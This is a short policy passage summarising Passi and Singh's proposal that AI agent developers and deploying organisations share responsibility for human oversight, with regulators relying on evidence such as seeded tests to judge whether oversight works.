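Passi and Singh propose keeping human oversight but sharing responsibility for it. They say companies that build agents should make the agents' work easier to inspect and control, and organisations that use them should give overseers enough time and authority, report failures and allow independent review. These measures would make it harder to blame the reviewer alone, but a regulator would still need evidence, such as results from seeded tests, to know whether the oversight works. If the results were poor and a company could not afford more reviewers, it would have to run fewer agents or let them do less.
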